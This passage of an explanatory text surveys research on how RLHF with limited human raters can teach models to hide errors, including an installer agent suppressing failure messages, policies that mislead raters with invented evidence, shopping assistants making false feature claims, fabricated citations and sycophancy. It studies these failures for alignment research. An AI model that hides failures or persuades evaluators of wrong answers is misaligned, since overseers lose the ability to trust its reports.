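Accuracy can fall if raters also mistake correct answers for wrong ones. Suppose again that 30% of the reference policy's answers are correct and half of all its answers look right, but only a fifth of the answers that look right are correct. Strong training removes everything that looks wrong, including most of the correct answers, and accuracy drops to 20%. Training on appearance improves accuracy only when answers that look right are correct more often than answers that look wrong.

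Real training can differ from this calculation. A reward model may learn about a kind of error from pairs in which raters noticed it, and then give lower scores to outputs where they missed it. A short training run can also change the proportions of outputs within a class, since it reinforces common outputs more often than rare ones with the same reward.

### What a small lean does

The proportions inside a class hold only if raters choose between its members at random. Suppose they choose a subtly wrong answer over the correct one 55% of the time, perhaps because the wrong one sounds more confident. The subtly wrong answer then gets 0.2 more reward than the correct one under the margin rule, while the correct answer still scores 2 points above a visibly wrong one.

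| β | Correct, if raters choose at random | Correct, if 55% choose the error | Subtly wrong, if 55% choose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 53% | 49% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 17% | 83% |

With β at 0.5, the lean shifts the ratio of correct to subtly wrong answers from 3:2 to about 1:1. With β at 0.1, almost none of the answers look wrong, but only 17% are correct, a smaller share than before training.

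Accuracy peaks at about 50% when β is near 0.7 and falls as β gets smaller, while the average reward keeps rising.

A lean toward the correct answer has an equally large effect. If 55% of raters chose the correct answer, about 92% of the policy's answers would be correct with β at 0.1. Raters who only faintly detect an error can therefore still teach a policy to avoid it, unless something else about the wrong answer attracts them more strongly.

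### When raters see only part of the work

Raters who judge an AI agent may see only a log or summary of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns in that situation.

Let $s$ stand for everything that happened during a task, and let $G(s)$ be its return, meaning how good it really was. The rater sees only an observation, $o$. From this the rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the observation. The observation is then worth the average return under that belief:

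$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare these averages and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of what happened, although the rater judged only what was visible. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = (BG)(O(s))$$

where $O(s)$ is the observation that $s$ produces. Everything that produces the same observation gets the same reward, so it forms an indistinguishability class. The reward of the class is the average value of what the rater imagines might have happened. Training then maximises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, the policy's average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, when it should maximise $J$, its average of $G$. DPO has the same problem.

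If a rater knew exactly how the current policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Real raters don't have that knowledge. As training changes the policy, the events that produce a clean log can change while the rater's belief about clean logs stays the same.

### Hiding a failure

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software. Installing the first program is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install a second program, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress the error message, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a reported one. The rater reads only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as not having tried.

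The table compares two cases. In one, the second installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of it thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the other, the installation works 10% of the time, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| After the first program, the agent | True value, trusting rater | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
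|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries, and reports any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries, and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, the best policy reports failures, but RLHF selects the one that hides them. This rater is not especially naive. A log that reports a failure is certain to contain bad news, so hiding failures looks better to any rater who thinks a hidden failure is less than five-sixths likely.

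With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop, because the second installation fails nine times out of ten. But stopping produces the same log as a hidden failure, so RLHF selects an attempt that leaves failures visible. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF never chooses to stop, however suspicious the rater is. An attempt that hides failures produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better to the rater than stopping.

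Lang and colleagues simulated both cases with an artificial rater, and ordinary RLHF selected the policies predicted in the table. The simulations confirm the calculations but do not show how often such cases arise with human raters and language models.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe the two failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater overestimates or underestimates what happened:

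$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\;G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\;G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Write $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ for a policy's averages of these errors. Compared with another policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more and it looks better, so both $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are higher;
- overjustification if raters underestimate it less but it is really worse, so both $\bar{E}^{-}$ and $J$ are lower.

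The agent that hides failures shows deceptive inflation, a term whose definition concerns only the rater's errors and the policy's scores, so it applies whether or not the policy intends to deceive. The agent that openly makes a hopeless attempt shows overjustification. A human equivalent is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

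Suppose that the same events always produce the same observation. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not $J$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{true}}$ be one that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Then, by Theorem 4.5 in the paper, $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with $\pi_{\mathrm{true}}$.

The proof is short. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals the gap between appearance and truth:

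$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi_{\mathrm{true}}$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ raises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, so $\bar{E}^{+}$ has risen or $\bar{E}^{-}$ has fallen. A rise in $\bar{E}^{+}$ is deceptive inflation because $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is also higher, and a fall in $\bar{E}^{-}$ is overjustification because $J$ is also lower.

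The theorem doesn't cover the Suez example with random choices. A policy that always gave the correct year would look as good as possible, so it would maximise $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ as well as $J$. A policy that always gave a plausible wrong year would also maximise $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, so the reward doesn't favour removing hidden errors. How common they remain depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which Lang and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

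Raters could not always prevent these failures by voting differently. Suppose an agent can attempt a mediocre job or an excellent one, the finished jobs look the same, and attempts at the excellent one occasionally end in a visible mess. Both finished jobs get the same reward under any rule the raters follow. If that reward is higher than the reward for a mess, training selects the mediocre job, because attempting it never ends in a mess. If it is lower, training selects the mess. Training therefore never strictly favors attempting the excellent job, even if doing so is far better on average.

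### What can comparisons reveal about the true reward?

The failures described so far arise partly because standard RLHF wrongly assumes that raters see everything. A developer who knew what raters saw and believed could correct for this, but only if the raters' choices contained enough information.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when raters see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible course of events, up to a constant. The proof assumes that raters' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

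Raters' mistakes are useful because a rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose one rater values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. Without mistakes, they would make identical choices between outcomes, even though the first would prefer an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes to a guarantee of the middle one, and the second would prefer the guarantee. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater would often confuse the lower two outcomes and the second would often confuse the upper two, so the error rates reveal how far apart each rater's values are.

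Raters who see only part of the work leave gaps that no amount of data can fill. Suppose a rater believes that an answer that looks right is correct with probability 90% and contains a hidden error with probability 10%. Compare two possible sets of values:

| | Correct answer | Hidden error | Average for an answer that looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's true values | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Alternative values | −1 | 9 | 0 |

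Both sets of values predict the same choice in every comparison, but a policy trained on the alternative set would learn to produce hidden errors. Even a developer who knew the rater's beliefs exactly could not tell from the choices which set was right.

Lang and colleagues describe the full range of such alternatives with two linear maps. $B$ turns the returns into the averages that the rater perceives. $\Gamma$ builds a return by adding up rewards for the individual states that a task passes through, with later rewards discounted if necessary. If a developer knows $B$ and has unlimited comparisons, a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the data exactly when

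$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where $c$ is a constant. A change $G'$ lies in $\ker B$, the kernel of $B$, if it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. In the table, the change is −2 for a correct answer and +18 for a hidden error, and 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 18 = 0. The change must also lie in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, the image of $\Gamma$, meaning that some set of rewards for individual states can produce it. The paper calls the intersection of the two sets the ambiguity.

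For single answers, the second condition doesn't reduce the ambiguity. If every answer can have its own reward, $\Gamma$ can produce any change, so the ambiguity is all of $\ker B$. Whenever two answers always look the same, there are fewer observations than answers, so $\ker B$ has nonzero elements and some ambiguity remains.

The ambiguity can disappear in longer tasks, where the same steps recur in different combinations. In another of the paper's examples, an installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. From other logs, a developer can learn the value of the earlier steps and the penalty for a failure, and use these to work out that making no attempt is worth 1 point. If the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely and values the ambiguous log at 3.5 points, a successful installation must be worth 6.

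The ambiguity remains in the example with hidden failures, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The raters' choices therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, and are consistent with a reward that favours suppressing the messages.

In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the artificial rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF selected a wrong policy in all four, and the version given the beliefs selected the best policy in three. In one of those three, the data still fit other reward functions, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also give an example in which some reward functions that fit the data lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does, so modelling beliefs is not always safer.

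When there is no ambiguity, a developer doesn't need to know the rater's beliefs perfectly. A small enough error in $B$ causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. But this bound can be very loose if the rater's beliefs almost leave an ambiguity.

### Could developers model what raters believe?

Nobody assigns probabilities to everything an agent might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Each output $y$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(y)$, and the rater believes it has strengths $\epsilon(y)$. If $w$ lists how much the rater values each feature, then

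$$\text{true value} = \lambda(y)\cdot w, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \epsilon(y)\cdot w$$

When raters miss a feature, they believe its strength is zero, although its true strength is above zero. The aim is to learn $w$ from the strengths raters believe are there and then apply it to the true strengths.

In one of the paper's examples, a rater scores several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the rater never notices such flaws, the scores contain no information about how bad they are. A reward that favours flaws would fit the scores just as well as the correct reward.

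When a rater misses a flaw and scores the program as if it were valid, the developer can correct the score by adding another program whose flaw the rater does notice. Suppose the rater gives a valid program 1 point and an otherwise identical program with an obvious flaw −4 points. The flaw lowers the score by 5 points, so the program with the missed flaw should also get −4 instead of 1. This works even if the rater never notices the missed flaw, as long as the developer knows about it and knows that the rater missed it.

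Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the true feature strengths of every possible output are a weighted sum of the strengths that the rater perceives in some outputs. This requires, at a minimum, that raters sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. Braz and colleagues found that developers were far more likely to detect a vulnerability when asked to focus on security, so labels collected under that instruction could show how much raters object to security flaws. But no instruction would help raters label errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise.

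A developer would also need to know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, but no one has a complete list of the features people care about. The paper shows that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The researchers suggest building one from the internal activations of a large AI model, because earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in such activations.

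The procedure would have three steps:

1. Run one version of the AI model that understands the outputs fully, and another that understands them only as well as the rater does.
2. Fit a set of weights that predicts the rater's scores from the activations of the limited version.
3. Apply the same weights to the activations of the full version to score outputs for training.

The limited version of the model is the hardest part, because it has to miss the same things the rater misses. If the rater's only limitation is missing information, developers can withhold that information from the model. Otherwise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They warn that a model can imitate a person's mistakes in its output while its activations still represent the truth. An earlier checkpoint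 may also make different mistakes than a person would.

The proof also assumes that raters give numerical scores. Pairwise choices leave an unknown constant in the scores, which is harmless only if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every output. Activations generally don't have that property, and the researchers leave the question of how much this matters to experiments. They did not test any of the proposal on real models or raters.

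The proposal is most useful when it is unclear how much people would mind something they failed to notice. They would clearly mind a wrong date or a bug, so an AI model that can detect one could point it out to the rater. This avoids having to model the rater's beliefs, but the rater must judge whether the AI model is right.

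## Does training for human approval make errors harder to see?

In the Suez calculation with random choices, training made the remaining errors harder to see simply by removing the visible ones. But training might also teach the policy to make errors that are more persuasive.

Accuracy can help tell the two explanations apart. Under the first, correct answers and hidden errors both become more common, while under the second, hidden errors increase relative to correct answers.

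### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from before and after training. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are small by current standards.

In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading dataset whose gold labels come from several people working without a time limit. In the second task, the policy solved programming problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

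Wen and colleagues used three rewards:

- For questions, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- Also for questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- For code, a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This rule stood in for human raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

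The 35 raters for the question task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters did not know which version of the policy had written an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They rated how confident they were that the output was correct, in steps of 25%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

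| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Code, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

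The last column covers only problems that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the increase can't have come from the trained policy solving the easy problems and leaving the hard ones. Training could still have caused it by removing the more obvious wrong answers to those problems.

Raters' comments suggest that after training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence, some of it invented, seemed more relevant. They also suggest that programs were harder to read but more often passed the few tests that raters tried.

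### Was it the raters or the reward?

Raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the policy's outputs after it was trained as before. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On code, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on code, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result either. The evidence is weakest for code, where there were only ten raters and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

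Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the 250 problems again. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than under training for approval. How convincing the errors become therefore depends on the reward, not just on reinforcement learning. This control is less informative than it looks for question answering, because its reward ignored the quality of the arguments. The arguments were often unconvincing, so raters tended to choose "unsure", which counted as not approving.

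The time limits probably made raters easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so raters had to rely partly on the policy's argument. But these raters were probably more careful than most. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for questions and 20 for code, and dropped those who did badly in training, agreed blindly, cheated or were careless.

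The code reward only simulated a rater, but fairly well. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the question-answering result. They found in the experiment's code that the policy received only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

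When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. Their trained policies also favored one letter, A or B, picking it about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and had the policy reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again cut part of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages.

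Chandna and colleagues report that "reward hacking" disappeared in both runs, by which they mean that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But in the run with missing text, the policy could still have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as it did in the original experiment. We don't know whether this happened, because nobody showed that policy's answers to human raters.

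According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as deliberate, since real raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable argument for using a reward model that can't check the passage, but a weaker one for hiding the passage from the policy, because developers would normally give a policy the text it has to answer questions about.

The question task therefore shows what can happen when a policy can't find the right answer and its reward depends on sounding right. It is poor evidence about RLHF on questions that a policy can answer. The code result is less affected, but about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the code policy.

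### Fewer visible errors, or more persuasive ones?

The published figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that raters approve, $C$ the share that are correct, and $B$ the share that are both. Raters make a mistake when they approve a wrong output or reject a correct one, so their error rate is

$$E = (A - B) + (C - B) = A + C - 2B$$

If $C$ does not change, the rise in $B$ is half the difference between the rise in approval and the rise in the error rate. The rest of the extra approval went to wrong outputs:

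| Task and reward | Change in correct outputs approved | Change in wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +1 point | +8 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | −5 points | +11 points |
| Code, two simple tests | 0 points | +14 points |

According to Chandna and colleagues' figures, about 52% of answers and 35% of programs were correct before training. Both shares are higher than the raters' error rates at that point, so by the formula, $B$ was more than half of $A$, which means most of the outputs that raters approved were correct. If training had only made such outputs more common, most of the extra approvals would also have gone to correct outputs. Instead, nearly all of them went to wrong ones, which supports the second explanation.

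These estimates could be off by several points, because each comparison uses only 250 problems and correctness changed slightly. The policies were also trained with substitutes for the raters, which may have favoured different outputs than the raters would have.

One pair of programs also points towards persuasion. Both were wrong, but the one written before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the one written after training passed 26.8%. The rater recognized that the first was wrong but approved the second, which had passed every test the rater wrote. If training only removed visible errors, one would not expect the later program to be further from correct, though a single example can't show how common this is.

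### Claims that the user cannot check

A shopping assistant provides a cleaner test because it knows facts about the products that the customer doesn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise customers who could see prices but not features. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service. When the customer rated the service right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. When the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought really had 8K resolution, satisfaction and real value both rose.

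*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), examines what the trained assistants claimed about the feature a customer wanted:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the product lacked the feature, the assistants said so in 25.8% of answers, down from 61.9%. False claims therefore replaced true ones, which would not happen if training only removed visible errors. The assistants' internal estimates of the truth, which the researchers inferred from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, changed much less than their claims.

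This is good evidence that a reward based on immediate satisfaction can favour falsehoods that a customer can't detect. It is weaker evidence about people, because the customer was a language model and the task gave the assistant an unusually direct reason to mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that real users' ratings can also make a model more likely to give answers that please them.

Invented citations are another error that readers can detect only by checking. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models, which have had no assistant training, and 56.7% in models at later stages. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the assistant-trained models but not in the three base models.

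Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. A simple preference model given only the surface features of citations rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A careless rater might do the same, but the trained models may have added citations simply because they were instructed to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study never varied the reward.

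### When does training amplify a flaw?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact condition for when training makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference policy's answers to a prompt show the behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Under ideal training, the share changes by

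$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training is weak (large $\beta$), comparing average rewards is usually enough. As training gets stronger, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

For example, suppose 30% of answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Of the answers that agree, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. Every correction has a reward of 1, so corrections have a higher average reward than answers that agree, which average 0.3. Weak training, with $\beta$ at 2, lowers the share of answers that agree to 26%. Stronger training, with $\beta$ at 0.5, raises it to 71%, because the rare answers with a reward of 3 become much more common. A developer who tested only weak training would expect sycophancy to fall.

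The same formula applies to hidden errors, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In the Suez example, hidden errors meet the condition even when raters never prefer them to correct answers, because raters prefer them to visible errors. To show that training favours persuasive errors, researchers have to compare them only with correct answers. Sycophancy is simpler because the paper divides answers into only two groups, so any increase in agreement means fewer corrections.

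To see how often the condition holds, the researchers collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophantic agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

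This test confirms the direction of the effect, but part of the result is almost automatic, since picking answers with high reward scores will tend to pick any trait that raises the score. The researchers had also instructed a model to agree or disagree, and its answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

The paper also derives the smallest penalty that stops the increase. This penalty, $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$, is subtracted from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever it is positive. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, a penalty of about 0.86 would return agreement to 30%. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement during training, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief. Applying it to hidden errors would require detecting the errors, and a developer who could detect them could correct the labels instead.

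Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, mostly taken before and after each stage of training. Base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave in to that reply more often than its base model.

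This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore can't show how much of the change came from raters' preferences.

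## Should ties be dropped, guessed or modelled?

Developers treat pairs that raters can't tell apart in five main ways. They can drop the ties, make raters guess, count each tie as half a win for each output, ask for a graded judgement such as "slightly better", or fit a model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. Christiano and colleagues counted half-wins in 2017. Meta made raters choose for Llama 2 and dropped close pairs for Llama 3.

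### Two formulas with room for a tie

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model more than fifty years ago. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. If the reward margin is $d$ and the threshold is $\ln\nu$, then

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \ln\nu), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d - \ln\nu), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})$$

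At $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the formula turns back into Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's 1970 version starts from a different idea, that a tie option should not change the odds between winning and losing. Those odds stay at $e^{d}$, as in Bradley–Terry, and the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two chances:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{e^{-d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}$$

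Here ties disappear at $\nu = 0$. Chen and colleagues, who built both formulas into DPO, set $\nu$ to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson. With these values, two equally good outputs tie exactly half the time under either formula, but the predictions differ for unequal outputs:

| Margin | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
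| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.30, 0.03 |

At a margin of 1, raters who name a winner pick the better output 81% of the time under Rao–Kupper and 73% under Davidson, which is the same as without a tie option. The tie option removes mostly doubtful choices under Rao–Kupper, so the remaining ones are more reliable, while under Davidson it removes the same proportion of good and bad choices. A developer could find out which formula fits better by giving some raters a tie button and forcing others to choose.

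### How a tie pulls the margin towards zero

Training adjusts the margin to make the recorded outcome more probable. The slope of the outcome's log-probability therefore shows which way a label pushes the margin, and how hard. For a tie, the slopes are

$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } -\big(P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})\big), \qquad \text{Davidson: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})\big), \qquad \text{half a win each: } -\big(\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

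All three gradients push the margin towards zero, and they are zero when the margin is zero. At a margin of 1 they are −0.37 for Rao–Kupper, −0.12 for Davidson and −0.23 for the third method, so a tie pushes about three times as hard under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson. The push is the same whatever produced the margin. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes that developers add ties on purpose to weaken spurious features.

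A forced choice on the same pair pushes the margin up by 0.27 if the rater picks the higher-scoring output and down by 0.73 if the rater picks the other. If the rater tosses a coin, the average push is −0.23, the same as when each output gets half a win. Counting a tie as half a win each therefore has the same average effect as having raters guess at random, but without the noise.

### What each treatment would learn

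Suppose the true margin is 1 and labels are unlimited. The reward model then learns the following margins:

| Treatment of ties | If raters follow Rao–Kupper ($\nu = 3$) | If raters follow Davidson ($\nu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Guess at random, or half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit the matching formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the margin under Rao–Kupper, because only the easier choices remain, but does not distort it under Davidson. Counting each tie as half a win for each output shrinks the margin under both. With Davidson's formula at $\nu = 1$, this halves every margin, and developers could undo it by halving $\beta$ when they train the policy. With Rao–Kupper's formula, small margins shrink by a quarter and large ones by a smaller proportion, so no single change to $\beta$ would correct them all.

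Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the shrinkage for Rao–Kupper in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. If raters settle their ties at random, a standard reward model learns

$$\hat{d} = d + \ln\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)\,e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu\, e^{-d}}$$

The error is at most $\ln\big((1+\nu^2)/2\nu\big)$, which is 0.51 at $\nu = 3$. Each learned margin corresponds to exactly one true margin, so the researchers could also solve the equation for $d$. This lets them correct the margins in existing forced-choice datasets, where nobody knows which labels were ties.

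They tried the correction on HH-RLHF with Pythia, a family of small language models. At 160 million parameters, ordinary DPO matched 53.3% of the held-out human labels, while the corrected version matched between 55.8% and 60.4%, with the best result at $\nu = 5$. At 2.8 billion parameters and the same $\nu$, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2. These win rates exclude comparisons that the AI judges scored as ties.

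The correction assumes that raters settle ties at random, which is false if they share a preference for longer outputs. Suppose two outputs are equally good, half the raters see a tie, and 60% of those pick the longer output when forced to choose. If the other raters split evenly, the longer output gets 55% of the votes and a margin of 0.20. The correction assumes that random choices shrank this margin and raises it to 0.27, but the correct margin is zero.

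Liu, Ge and Zhu also had two language models label ties in HH-RLHF, to train on them with the Rao–Kupper formula. Llama 3 found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs and Qwen2 found 3,553. Both shares are far below the 73% that Revel and colleagues got from GPT-4 Turbo's separate marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. The number of ties depends heavily on the judge and the question. As Liu, Ge and Zhu raised the share of ties in the training data, the tie-aware model won more often against ordinary DPO. It won well over half the time when the data contained only ties, although ordinary DPO then had only forced labels on tied pairs to learn from.

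### Ties in DPO

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding ties to DPO instead of dropping them. They had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each Chinese or French sentence into English several times, then scored the translations against human ones using BLEURT, an automatic measure. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie.

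Ordinary DPO had to treat each tied pair as a win for one output. Adding these pairs made translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO, trained on both clear and tied pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference policy.

Dropping ties from ordinary DPO therefore gave good translations, but it left the model with strong opinions about translations of nearly equal quality. The table shows the margins on held-out Chinese sentences with $\beta$ at 0.1:

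| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson version | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The average margin on tied pairs was close to zero for every method. But after training on clear pairs only, individual ties typically had larger margins, in either direction, than the average clear pair. Chen and colleagues also used the Rao–Kupper formula to sort held-out pairs into wins and ties. The model trained on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties and 87% of the clear pairs, while the Rao–Kupper version identified 72% of the ties and 75% of the clear pairs.

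The researchers explain the smaller distance this way: when two outputs have equal reward, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy, so training on ties helps keep the policy close to the reference.

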